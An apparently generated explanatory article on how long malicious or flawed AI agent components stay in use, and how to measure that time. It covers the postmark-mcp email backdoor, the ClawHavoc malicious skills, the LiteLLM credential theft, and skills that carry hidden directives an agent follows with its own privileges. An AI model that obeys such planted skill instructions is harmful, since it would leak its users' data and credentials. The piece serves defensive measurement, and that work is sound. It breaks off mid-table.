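# How long flawed or malicious agent components stay in use, and how to shorten that time

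## Agent components and the stages of an exposure window

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing files, querying a database or sending an email. The model only produces text, so other software carries out each action, and the person who runs the agent has usually never met the people who wrote that software. An agent component is any replaceable part of that software, such as a tool server, a skill, a plugin or an ordinary software package. Some components contain mistakes that an attacker can exploit, and others are designed to steal. Both kinds can run for a while before anyone notices, and they often keep running after the author has published a fix or a catalogue has withdrawn them. The exposure window lasts from the first use of a bad version until it is removed or repaired on the last machine.

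### How a component reaches an agent

A tool server is a program that offers an agent a set of operations, such as sending an email or listing the tables in a database. Agents usually connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host is the application the user interacts with. It creates one client for each server, and the server can be a process on the user's own machine or a service elsewhere. According to Google Cloud's *MCP server overview*, a local server exchanges data with the application through the machine's standard input and output, while a remote server runs on its provider's infrastructure and answers at a web address.

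A local server is typically distributed as a package, a bundle of code with a version number. Its author uploads the package to a registry, a public catalogue from which people install components, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Publishing on npm takes an account and a single command, as Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) points out. When the user enters the package's name in the host's settings, the machine downloads and keeps a copy of the code, and the host starts it, commonly with the user's own permissions.

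A remote server leaves no such copy. The user stores an address, and the operator can replace the code behind it for everybody at once, so repairs and malicious substitutions both take effect quickly. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) counted 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026; 73.1% of the version records named a package and 35.9% a remote address, so some named both. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name. The protocol does not notify installed clients of such a move. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine migrations, but a takeover would look the same from the client's side.

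Skills are simpler still. Agent Skills, the format's official site, defines a skill as a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and written instructions; scripts and reference material are optional. Installing a skill means copying its folder. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent uses a skill. At start-up, the agent receives only the name and description of each skill. When a request seems to match one, the agent reads the full instructions. If the instructions call for a bundled script, the agent runs it and receives only the output, so a script can run without the model seeing its code.

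A skill can do damage without containing any code. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that 55.7% of the 48,682 skills in a full March 2026 collection of ClawHub, the largest public skill registry, were pure text. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) distinguishes malicious scripts from malicious directives written into a skill's text. The agent reads these directives and follows them with its own privileges. A scanner that looks only for bad code will miss them.

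Registries also differ in what they hold. npm and PyPI hold code, whereas the official MCP Registry holds descriptions that point to it. A sample entry for an email server in the Model Context Protocol documentation contains little more than a title, a description, and the name and version of an npm package. The Model Context Protocol project leaves security scanning to the package registries and to the marketplaces that copy its entries, perhaps once an hour. When the registry launched in September 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) announced that maintainers could remove malicious entries after a complaint. Removing an entry deletes only the pointer, so the package remains on npm until someone removes it there too. Neither removal affects copies already on users' machines.

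Few people may be looking at many of the skills on ClawHub. The number of visible skills there nearly doubled in 91 days in the first half of 2026, and *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 77.86% of ClawHub's skills had neither a star nor a comment.

### Accidental flaws and malicious code

Anthropic's tool server for the version-control program Git, mcp-server-git, is an example of a component with an accidental flaw. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that versions before 2025.12.17 passed certain arguments straight to the Git command line without checking them. Anyone who could influence those arguments could add an extra option, and the resulting command ran with the server's privileges, which typically included access to the developer's files and credentials. The server did its job throughout, and users could remove the flaw by updating once Anthropic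 had fixed it.

An update can't fix a component that was malicious from the start, because no good version exists. In June 2026 OSV, a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, listed an npm package called mcp-server-postgres. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) reports that the package's publisher used the name of the official Postgres database server without its prefix. On installation, the package ran a script that sent the machine's name, the working directory and some version details to an outside address. That address contains the words "canary-log", so the package may have been an experiment to see how many people would be fooled by the name. The database still classifies it as malicious, and a person installing it had no way to tell.

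Good components can also turn malicious. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) marks versions 2.4.10, 2.4.11 and 2.4.12 of the MCP server from Postman, a developer tools company, as malicious. It links them to Shai-Hulud, a November 2025 campaign against well-known npm packages. *MCP-38* (2026) lists the usual routes, including a stolen maintainer account, a poisoned dependency, a compromised build system and a backdoor in an update that otherwise works. Updating normally fixes an accidental flaw, but here it introduces the malicious code, and going back to an older version may be the remedy. Skills can be changed in the same way. Li and colleagues explain that users approve a skill's identity rather than a particular version of its text, so the approval still applies if someone later alters the text.

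When the exposure window starts depends on how the component came to be harmful. For an accidental flaw, it starts with the first use of the first version that contained the flaw, which may be long before anyone suspects a problem. For a component built to steal, it starts with the first installation. For a component that turned bad later, it starts with the first bad version, no matter how long the clean versions were in use.

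### Five dates and three periods

Five dates describe any of these cases:

- **First use:** the bad version runs on someone's machine for the first time.
- **Discovery:** a defender recognises that it is bad.
- **Public notice:** users can learn of the problem from a report or an advisory.
- **Fix or takedown:** a repaired version appears, or the registry stops offering the bad one.
- **Last machine cleaned:** no machine still runs the bad version.

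The undetected period runs from first use to discovery, the response period from discovery to the fix or takedown, and the residual period from there to the last machine. Together they make up the window:

exposure window = undetected period + response period + residual period

Public notice does not mark the start or end of any stage in this sum. It can come before the fix, on the same day or after it. Its date still needs to be recorded, because users cannot act on a flaw that only its maintainer knows about, and attackers also read advisories.

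The window covers all machines together. A machine where the bad version was installed in the morning and removed in the evening was exposed for only that day, even if the window lasted a year. Cleaning a machine can also require more than uninstalling the component. Agents load standing instructions from files such as AGENTS.md at every start, and a skill that can write to the disk can change those files, as Li and colleagues note. Deleting the skill doesn't undo those changes, so the agent's behaviour stays altered.

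Exposure means that a bad version is in place and could do harm, while exploitation means that the harm happens. Someone who ran the old mcp-server-git for months, but whom no attacker ever targeted, was exposed throughout and lost nothing. With mcp-server-postgres, exposure and exploitation coincided because the script ran during installation. Harm can also continue after exposure ends, since a stolen password works until its owner changes it. The duration of exposure therefore measures the opportunity for harm, and counting victims requires separate evidence.

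### The case of postmark-mcp

Postmark is a service that delivers email for other companies' software. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, had published the code of an MCP server on GitHub but not on npm. A developer with the account name phanpak copied the code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. According to Koi Security, which found the problem, the versions up to 1.0.15 worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address of the developer's. Postmark calls the package a fake, and its name was misleading from the first release. But it belongs with the components that turn bad because its behaviour changed later, so its exposure window starts with version 1.0.16.

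| Date | postmark-mcp | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First use | 17 September 2025 or soon after | Estimated from the known release date |
| Discovery | Between 17 and 25 September | Estimated |
| Public notice | 25 September | Known |
| Takedown | Between 24 and 26 September | Estimated |
| Last machine cleaned | No record | Unknown |

The release date of 1.0.16 comes from The Hacker News (2025). It stands in for the date of first use because the reports do not record the first installation. First use could have been later than the release, but not earlier. Harm began a little after installation on each machine. According to PromptRiskDB's *Poisoned Postmark MCP Server Email Exfiltration*, organisations received the bad version when they upgraded, and the malicious line ran when someone told an agent to use the server's tools.

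The date of public notice is the best established of the five. Semgrep and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* both date Koi's report to 25 September. Entries in the databases that security tools use followed a day later. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) appeared at 04:14 UTC on 26 September, and Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) has the same date.

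The takedown date has to be inferred. Koi wrote to the developer, who did not answer and deleted the package. Digitpatrox's *Unofficial Postmark MCP npm silently stole users' emails*, a repost of an article by the news site BleepingComputer, reports that the malicious version was on npm for a week and that the developer removed it the day after BleepingComputer asked for comment. Cyware's *Unofficial Postmark MCP npm silently stole users' emails* (2025) dates that article to 26 September, but Koi's report of 25 September already mentions the deletion. The package therefore probably disappeared on the 24th or 25th, and on the 26th at the latest, unless one of the two texts was changed after publication.

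The discovery date is the least certain. Koi writes that its detection engine caught the backdoor as soon as version 1.0.16 introduced it, but does not say what day its researchers looked at the alert. A sentence in The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* could mean either that Koi flagged the update on 17 September or that the update came out that day. If someone at Koi recognized the backdoor at once, the undetected period lasted hours and the response period about a week. If the alert waited in a queue until the 24th, the undetected period lasted about a week and the response period hours. Counting the automatic alert as the discovery is generous to Koi, because the alert could protect only Koi's own customers until Koi told others. Either way, the bad version was available for seven to nine days from release to takedown.

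The residual period has no end date. "The removal from npm does not remove it from the clients," Idan Dardikman, Koi's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine. Installed packages kept blind-copying emails for as long as their owners used them. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, was still spreading the warning on 1 October in *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025). The seven to nine days are therefore a minimum for the exposure window. Statisticians call such a case censored because the data end before the case does. Durations can be estimated from unfinished cases, and installed copies can be disabled remotely, but neither was done here.

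Published figures for how many people the package reached vary in reliability. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads, but that count includes clean versions, and one machine can download a package several times or never run it. Koi admits that its victim figures are guesses. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and treated those as 300 organisations. It then assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gave 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. Only the weekly download figure comes from a count. Infosecurity Magazine also gives 300 organisations but derives them from 15,000 users. Since 20% of 15,000 is 3,000, the user figure probably has an extra zero.

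All the clean versions of the package probably came out within about two days. The Hacker News dates the first upload to 15 September, two days before the malicious release, and the counted total of 1,643 downloads is consistent with that short history. A package with 1,500 downloads every week for months would have collected far more. This casts doubt on part of Koi's account, which describes a tool that had become part of developers' daily work and warns of packages that stay legitimate for months before they turn malicious.

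## Collecting the dates and estimating how long exposure lasts

Reconstructing the postmark-mcp case required company reports, news articles and two databases, and three of its five dates are still estimates. Estimating a typical duration requires the same work for dozens or hundreds of cases. Software can do much of this work, but someone has to decide what each database's dates mean, how to count cases that have not ended, and how to allow for flaws nobody has found yet.

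### Where each date comes from

Besides OSV, two public databases are useful. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) covers flaws with a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known flaw. The code-hosting site GitHub also runs an advisory database. Registries record when components were uploaded, and any organisation can keep a list of the components its machines run.

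| Date | Where to look | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| First use | Upload time of the first bad version; installation dates in a local inventory | Take the upload time as the earliest possible date |
| Discovery | Timeline in the advisory or the researcher's report | Take the public notice or the deliberate fix, whichever came first, as the latest possible date |
| Public notice | Earliest entry in OSV, GitHub or NVD, or an earlier public issue | Keep the range, even if it is a whole year |
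| Fix or takedown | Upload time of the repaired version; the registry's removal notice | Take the last day the bad version was available and the first day it was gone |
| Last machine cleaned | Dated inventories | Count the case as open on the day of the last inventory |

Database entries usually identify bad versions by number, not date, so finding when exposure began means looking up the first affected version and then getting its upload date from the registry. *Open Source Vulnerability format* (Chang and Cox, 2023) defines the format that OSV uses. Its "introduced" and "fixed" fields hold version numbers, and the only date every entry must include is when it was last modified. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) combined the sources this way for about 1,500 npm vulnerabilities. It counted exposure from when the first affected version appeared on npm, and used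 the earlier publication date where OSV and NVD differed. Studies that count from the advisory leave out the time before it, when users already had the flaw.

Some entries list "0" as the introducing version, which means the "beginning of time", according to a comment in the code of Go, Google's programming language. This is accurate if the package was malicious from the start, and the date of the first upload is then the right one to use. For an accidental flaw, "0" may only mean that nobody looked for the version that introduced it.

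The project's version history can then help estimate when a flaw was introduced. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) does this by averaging the dates of the earlier changes that last touched the lines around each fix. In a test on 1,171 flaws whose origin was already known, the method was unreliable for single flaws, with errors that had a standard deviation of more than 900 days. Averages across flaws were more accurate, with a margin of error of ±395 days for 20 flaws and ±176 days for 100. That is tolerable for old projects such as the Linux kernel, where flaws last for years. But MCP has existed only since November 2024, so an error of a year would cover most of a tool server's history. For these servers, it is better to read the history by hand and find the first release that contains the faulty change.

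One advisory can have several publication dates. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the day a project publishes its advisory, the day NVD publishes an entry and the day GitHub reviews it. The review matters because GitHub's automatic alerts for vulnerable packages draw on reviewed advisories. Until about April 2026, GitHub reviewed advisories almost as soon as they came out. From May, reviews fell behind and arrived in bursts, with a single review date sometimes covering several weeks of publications. Anyone who used the review date as the date of public notice would wrongly conclude that disclosure slowed down that spring, when only GitHub's queue had grown. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) reports that the delay also depends on an advisory's route, with a median of about 2 days from patch to review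 for advisories that began in a project's own repository and 28 days for those that came through NVD.

The publication date is also a poor substitute for the discovery date. In the npm data of Robinson and colleagues, 83.1% of vulnerabilities had a fix before they had a public entry, so using the publication date would give most of them a negative response period. Some of these cases reflect coordinated disclosure, in which the maintainer learned of the flaw privately and published it once the fix was ready. In others, a maintainer removed the flaw in an ordinary update without labelling it as a security fix, and possibly without noticing the flaw. The discovery date then stays unknown, even though the repair date is certain.

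### Gaps in the records of malicious packages

Entries for malicious packages rarely include a takedown date. OSV's *Vulnerability Database* lists them with a publication time and the words "No fix available", but neither shows when the package was removed. When the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, launched its public collection of malware reports, it complained that removals "often occur without any public record", according to ITPro's *OpenSSF malicious packages repository launches in bid to counter security threats*. Researchers can estimate the date by copying the registry's package list at regular intervals. Robinson and colleagues took their package names from a project that did this weekly for npm. If a package is in one weekly copy and missing from the next, the takedown happened within those seven days.

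A package may remain available after its takedown date. Many developers install Python packages from mirrors, which are servers that copy PyPI, and mirrors do not always delete packages that PyPI has removed. In *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) recovered malicious packages from four Chinese mirrors after PyPI had removed them, and found that over 72% of reported packages stayed on mirrors for an extended period. Anyone installing from those mirrors could still get the malware.

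The records also need cleaning. GitHub began importing OpenSSF's collection in 2026, and GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* reports that some records listed no usable version, many had an empty description, and a separate folder held reports that had turned out to be wrong. More than half of the new npm reports each month came from GitHub itself, so adding the two databases together would count those packages twice. The OSV format has fields for withdrawn entries and for the same flaw's IDs in other databases, and a study should use both before counting.

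A sample drawn from today's registry leaves out packages that have already been removed. Robinson and colleagues picked 1.5 million npm package names at random and dropped about 400,000 because the packages were no longer available or only a placeholder remained. That makes sense for studying flaws in packages people can still install. A study of malicious packages that did the same would drop every successful takedown, leaving only the packages the registry had failed to remove.

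Public databases do not cover private machines, so they cannot supply the last of the five dates. OpenSSF's *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* shows how to compare a lock file, the list of exact package versions a project uses, with OSV's malware records. In its example, the scanner identifies a malicious release of LiteLLM, a Python package. A single scan shows only what a machine has now. To calculate durations, an organisation has to keep dated copies of its lists, so that when an advisory comes out it can look up when the bad version was installed and removed. A skill may have no version number, so the list should include a fingerprint of the skill folder's contents. A remote tool server may have no upload time to look up, and the user's own logs may be the only record of when its behaviour changed.

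### A dataset of 24 MCP vulnerabilities

The dataset in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* shows that the public record of agent components is still thin. A search of the CVE database for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol" returned 119 records for the period from January 2025 to February 2026. Removing duplicates and rejected entries left 108. Of these, 72 were not about the protocol, since MCP is also an abbreviation in chip packaging, industrial control and health care. Another 8 mentioned the protocol only in passing, and 4 were incomplete or unconfirmed. Of the remaining 24 vulnerabilities, 11 are in servers, 8 in clients and 5 in the software kits developers use to build both. Fourteen are rated critical and 7 high.

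For 20 of the 24 vulnerabilities, the researchers' sources give only a year of disclosure. The dataset stores such a date as 1 January and marks it as imprecise, so 14 vulnerabilities appear to date from January 2025. The paper describes this pile-up as an artefact, but it describes the 7 entries in January 2026 as the next clear burst. That burst is very probably an artefact too, because 20 of the 21 entries in the two Januaries have only a year. The remaining 3 entries are in September and December 2025, so they must have real dates.

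Mistakes of this size would ruin any estimate of duration. If a flaw became public in December 2025 and the maintainer fixed it the same week, an entry dated 1 January 2025 would make a few days of exposure look like more than eleven months. Researchers can correct many of these dates, because each entry has a CVE number and NVD stores a publication time for it. Where no better date exists, researchers should record a range and calculate the duration with both the earliest and the latest possible date. If the two results lead to different conclusions, the case is inconclusive.

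The dataset also doesn't yet consistently include affected version ranges or links to the changes that fixed each flaw. Measuring exposure windows requires both, even with perfect disclosure dates. For now, the dataset is useful as a checked list of cases to start from.

### Cases that are still open

In any recent dataset, some flaws will still be unfixed when collection stops. These cases, such as postmark-mcp, are called censored. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) records three things for every case: the start date, the end date (the date of the fix, or the end of the study if there was none), and whether the flaw was fixed. The same layout works for agent components.

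In an example with eight reported flaws, maintainers fixed five of them, 3, 10, 20, 45 and 60 days after the report. The other three were still open when the data ended, 30, 90 and 90 days after the report. The five fixed cases average 27.6 days, but this figure leaves out the slowest cases because they are slow. Counting the three open flaws as fixed on their last recorded day raises the average to 43.5 days, which is still too low because all three were still open then.

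The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which statisticians have used since 1958, takes from each open case only what is known about it. The flaw that was open on day 30 counts as open up to day 30 and then drops out of the calculation. On each day with a fix, the method divides the number of flaws fixed that day by the number still under observation just before. The estimated share of flaws still open after *t* days is then

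S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for all fix days up to t

where *d* is the number fixed on a given day and *n* is the number still open and under observation just before it.

| Day | What happens | Under observation just before | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One fix | 8 | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| 10 | One fix | 7 | 87.5% × 6/7 = 75% |
| 20 | One fix | 6 | 75% × 5/6 = 62.5% |
| 30 | One open case leaves the data | 5 | 62.5% |
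| 45 | One fix | 4 | 62.5% × 3/4 = 46.9% |
| 60 | One fix | 3 | 46.9% × 2/3 = 31.3% |
| 90 | Two open cases leave the data | 2 | 31.3% |

The median is day 45, the first day on which the share of cases still open falls to half or less. The median of the fixed cases alone would have been 20 days. With only eight cases, the estimate is rough, and the share still open on day 45 has a standard error of about 19 percentage points.

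The method assumes that a case leaves the data for reasons unrelated to how quickly it would have been fixed. This holds if the flaw observed for 30 days was reported 30 days before the study ended. It fails if the flaw dropped out because its maintainer had abandoned the project, since abandoned projects fix flaws more slowly, if at all. The estimated exposure time would then be too short.

Averaging only the flaws that have been fixed underestimates how long fixes take. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers 53 flaws in 45 MCP servers. Maintainers had fixed 41 of them, taking 37.3 days on average from the first public report to the code change. The other 12 had been open for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended. Neither number is the average time to a fix, because the first leaves out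 the flaws that were still open and the second depends on when data collection ended. A Kaplan-Meier curve needs the individual durations, but the totals allow a rough estimate if flaws get fixed at a constant rate. The 53 flaws were open for about 2,637 days in total, and dividing that by the 41 fixes gives an average of about 64 days, not 37. For the eight flaws above, the same method gives a mean of 70 days and a median of 48, close to the Kaplan-Meier result.

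Even 64 days understates how long users are exposed. Four of the 41 flaws were still exploitable after the repair, and a change in the code doesn't protect users until the maintainer releases it and they install it.

Start dates can also be unknown. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) calls a fault left-censored if it was already there when the study period began. A bad component found in an organisation's first inventory is left-censored too, because it arrived at some unknown earlier time. Using the inventory date as the start would make the exposure look too short. Alexopoulos and colleagues avoided a similar error by leaving out Linux flaws that they could trace only to the first entry in the kernel's current version history, because the code in that entry is older than the history.

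### Flaws that nobody has found yet

The undetected period is harder to estimate than the response period. The data include reported flaws that remain unfixed, but they omit flaws that nobody has discovered, along with the long durations those flaws will eventually have. Statisticians call this truncation, and the Kaplan-Meier method can't correct for it because the number of flaws under observation is unknown.

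The effect is largest in a young ecosystem. Suppose developers introduce flaws evenly over one year, and each flaw takes two years on average to find. Suppose also that the discovery rate is constant, so that an old flaw is as likely to turn up tomorrow as a new one. A researcher looks at the data at the end of that first year. A flaw from January has had almost twelve months in which someone could find it, while a flaw from December has had a few weeks at most. The share found so far is

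1 − (1 − e^(−1/2)) / (1/2) ≈ 0.21

so 79% of the flaws are still unknown. The 21% in the data are mostly the ones that turned up quickly. A flaw that takes *t* years to find can be in the data only if someone introduced it at least *t* years before the end, which is true of a share 1 − t of the year's flaws. Weighting each possible duration by that share gives an observed mean of 0.31 years, or about 3.7 months. The true mean is 24 months.

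The observed mean is also almost useless for telling a fast ecosystem from a slow one, as the same calculation with other values shows:

| True mean time to discovery | Share found after one year | Observed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 57% | 2.9 months |
| 2 years | 21% | 3.7 months |
| 10 years | 5% | 3.9 months |

Under these assumptions, the observed mean stays below four months no matter how slow discovery is. If a report on a one-year-old type of component finds that people discover its flaws after about four months on average, the true average could still be ten years.

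The constant rate is a simplification, but it has some support. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that an exponential curve, which is what a constant rate produces, fits flaw lifetimes well across 11 large open-source projects. However, their data are also truncated, because they include only flaws that someone found and fixed. They also found that the average lifetime of fixed flaws rose by about 43 days per calendar year and kept pace with the age of the code. This can happen even if people are no worse at finding flaws, because flaws in older code can have existed for longer. Robinson and colleagues' Kaplan-Meier curve for the time from first affected release to publication is also truncated, because their database contains only published vulnerabilities.

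The best correction is to follow all components released in one quarter for the same fixed period and count the flaws found in that time. Researchers can then compare quarters fairly, because people had equally long to find flaws in each quarter's releases. This doesn't give the average time to discovery, but it shows whether early discovery is becoming more common. A quicker way is to thoroughly audit a random sample of components and date each flaw through the version history. This finds old flaws that would otherwise have stayed hidden, although an audit also misses some.

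### Averages, medians and cases that belong together

The Kaplan-Meier result is usually reported as a median, partly because the mean depends on how long the unfixed flaws will stay open. In the example with eight flaws, an estimated 31.3% were still open when the data ended. The median depends only on the day by which half were fixed. If fewer than half are ever fixed, there is no median, and the share still open after 30 or 90 days is the better figure.

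The median can be short even when the cases that matter most last a long time. Among older GitHub advisories that came through NVD, Segal and colleagues measured a median wait of 1.1 days for GitHub's review, but the slowest 5% took 338 days or longer. If an open case is equally likely to be fixed on any given day, the median is about 69% of the mean. When the median is a much smaller share than that, a minority of cases is lasting far longer than the rest. The mean is the right figure for total exposure, because multiplying it by the number of cases gives the total days. The median describes a typical case, so someone judging a registry should ask for both, or for the whole curve.

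The median exposure time also depends on whether cases are counted by package or by attacker. Suppose a registry removes 100 malicious packages from one attacker after one day each, and 10 unrelated packages after 30 days each. The median over all 110 packages is one day. Counting by attacker gives 11 cases, with a median of 30 days. The registry may have recognised one pattern quickly and been slow with everything else, which the one-day median would hide.

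Bulk events like this are common. Robinson and colleagues noticed a jump in published npm vulnerabilities around June 2018 and traced it to three weeks of entries from HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports. In GitHub's data, one agent project, openclaw, accounts for 629 of the reviewed advisories. Even the set of 24 MCP vulnerabilities includes three from Anthropic's mcp-server-git. If a single release fixes three flaws, their end dates count as only one observation of how quickly the maintainer fixes flaws.

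Segal and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole repositories. They draw repositories at random, with repeats allowed, until they have as many as the original data, and include all the advisories from each one drawn. They then recalculate the result and repeat the procedure many times. If the result changes a lot depending on whether openclaw is drawn, the uncertainty is large no matter how many advisories there are. For malicious packages, the natural unit to resample is the publisher or the campaign.

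### Days, machine-days and harm

All the durations so far are in calendar days, which is the easiest measure to obtain and the right one for judging how quickly a maintainer or registry acts. But it treats a flaw on three machines the same as a flaw on thirty thousand. Adding up the days each machine ran the bad version corrects this. If one machine ran it for 2 days, another for 5 and a third for 40, the total is 47 machine-days.

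An organisation with dated inventories can calculate machine-days exactly for its own machines. The number of installations worldwide is mostly guesswork, as it was with postmark-mcp. Internet scans also give very different counts. *Exposed by Design* (2026) ran four scans in July 2026 and confirmed about 640 MCP servers, whereas Censys, a company that maps the internet, had estimated over 21,000 endpoints in May. The four scans produced 972 sightings, of which 332 were repeats, so leaving in the duplicates would have inflated the count by about half. Neither the scans nor the Censys estimate covers local servers. A calculation of machine-days for a public tool server could therefore be off by a factor of thirty or more, and it should include a low and a high estimate.

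The aim is to reduce harm, which does not always grow with exposure time. A compromised package can steal credentials "the moment you install it", according to GitHub. For example, an accidental flaw might stay on 20 machines for 300 days, while a malicious package stays on 500 machines for 2 days and copies credentials during installation. The flaw lasts longer and also accumulates more machine-days, 6,000 compared with 1,000. But if attackers exploit the flaw at a rate of one machine per 10,000 machine-days, the expected number of victims is 0.6. The malicious package has up to 500 victims, depending on how many of the machines held credentials worth stealing.

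A faster defence also affects the two cases differently. Halving the life of the accidental flaw halves the expected number of victims. Taking the malicious package down after one day instead of two protects only people who would have installed it on the second day, and uninstalling it from machines that already have it comes too late to prevent the theft. The postmark-mcp backdoor copied each email as the agent sent it, so every day of use added to the damage and even late removal was worthwhile. When a component has stolen credentials, the record should also include the date the owner replaced them.

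## How long malicious packages, skills and tool servers stay available

The usual benchmark for malicious packages is *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020), which analysed 174 packages that attackers had uploaded to npm, PyPI and RubyGems (the registry for the Ruby language) between November 2015 and November 2019. Packages had been public for a mean of 209 days, and a median of 67, before an advisory or incident report named them.

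The median is only about a third of the mean, because a minority of packages went unnoticed for a very long time. The longest case, at 1,216 days, was rpc-websocket, an abandoned npm package that an attacker had taken over. On PyPI, the package jeilyfish downloaded a script that stole login keys from Windows machines. It appeared in December 2018 and drew no attention until a second package that referred to it came out almost a year later. Both were gone two weeks after that.

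The sample is biased both toward and against long-lived packages. Ohm and colleagues knew of 469 malicious packages but could obtain the code of only 174, mostly from mirrors and archives, because the registries had already deleted them. Packages that stay online longer leave more copies behind, so the sample probably contains too many long-lived ones. On the other hand, it excludes packages still undiscovered when collection ended. It also contains far fewer than 174 independent cases, since 157 of the packages belonged to 21 groups that shared code or depended on each other. The largest group had 36 packages, uploaded in two batches that each took half an hour or less.

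### PyPI's response times

In its review of the year, PyPI (2025) reported that it had processed more than 2,000 malware reports, 66% of them within 4 hours, 92% within 24 hours, and all within four days. These times exclude the period between a package's upload and the first report of it, which could be long.

The 2020 figures cover the time from upload to public report, which is roughly the undetected period, while PyPI's figures cover the response period. The difference between 209 days and 4 hours is therefore not a measured improvement. PyPI may well find malware faster than it did in 2019, but its response times don't measure how fast it detects malware.

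The percentages also count reports, not packages, so a package that a dozen people report can carry more weight than one that a single researcher reports. The remaining 8% amounts to at least 160 reports that took longer than a day.

### LiteLLM and telnyx

For two attacks in March 2026, PyPI has published both parts of the timeline. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call language models from many companies in the same way. Telnyx, a telephone and messaging company, offers a Python library under its own name. Attackers obtained upload tokens after an attack on Trivy, a security scanner, and published new releases of both libraries that collected credentials from any machine that installed them. PyPI's *Incident Report* gives these times:

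| | LiteLLM | telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Upload to quarantine | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |

Quarantine means PyPI stops people from installing a project while PyPI staff investigate it. LiteLLM's two parts add up to a minute less than the total, presumably because of rounding.

In those two and a half hours, the malicious LiteLLM releases had more than 119,000 downloads, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million downloads a week, or 1,500 to 2,000 a minute. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations were not set to a particular version and took the newest one. The rest were safe because their owners had chosen a specific version beforehand.

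If downloads came at a steady pace, about 62,000 happened before the first report and 57,000 after it, so even an instant response to that report would have prevented fewer than half. Probably far fewer than 119,000 machines were affected, because automated build systems download the same package again for each build. But these systems often hold the credentials that the attackers wanted.

Thirteen users reported LiteLLM, and PyPI's staff then quarantined it manually. The telnyx quarantine was automatic. PyPI quarantines a package automatically when the reports against it carry enough weight, and reports from people it trusts count for more. Quarantining telnyx still took 45 minutes longer from the first report. A likely reason is that the automatic system has to wait for further reports, which come in more slowly for a less popular package.

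Both attacks hit packages that already had many users, any of whom might notice something odd. PyPI says most malware arrives as a new package with no users, so these two timelines aren't representative of PyPI malware in general.

### ClawHavoc

ClawHub is the skill registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer and became popular within days of its release in January 2026. At that time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill there. Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, a report by a Chinese antivirus company, follows the first large attack on the registry day by day:

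- **27 January:** the account aslaep123 published the first malicious skill, which posed as a trading bot.
- **28 and 29 January:** three more appeared.
- **31 January:** seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from the account hightower6eu.
- **1 February:** Koi Security made the campaign public and named it ClawHavoc.
- **3 February:** a notice on GitHub announced that the skills had been removed by hand.
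- **5 February:** 60 skills from another account, moonshine-100rze, were still available. They had 14,285 downloads.

Most of the skills contained no malicious code. According to Koi (2026), their documentation told the user to install a "prerequisite" first. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive, which scanners cannot open. On a Mac, it was a command to paste into the terminal, which downloaded a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

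For most of these skills, the undetected period was about one day and the response period two to four days. That is slower than PyPI managed with LiteLLM, but much faster than the 2020 average. This was partly luck, because Koi decided to check every skill on ClawHub about two days before it published, and the main wave arrived during the audit. The first skill, from 27 January, had been available for five days when Koi published.

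Some skills remained available after they were removed from the website. ClawHub's operators also keep an archive on GitHub. According to the notes in haosdent's *Skills*, a copy of that archive, the archive holds all versions of all skills, and malicious ones stay in it briefly for analysis. In OpenSourceMalware's *malicious clawhub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight*, researchers complain that the archive kept serving malicious skills even though they raised the matter with the OpenClaw team several times.

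### Why the totals for ClawHub differ

Published counts of malicious skills on ClawHub range from 76 to 1,184. Koi found 341 among the 2,857 skills on the registry at the start of February, and 335 of them belonged to ClawHavoc. It raised its count to 824 on 16 February, when the registry held more than 10,700 skills. Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts on 5 February. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 627 in a snapshot of 66,157 skills from 20 April. *Technical Report* (2026) gives 76.

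| Count | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | *Technical Report* | Skills from an old copy of ClawHub that researchers had time to confirm by hand |
| 341 | Koi, 1 February | Skills on the registry during the audit |
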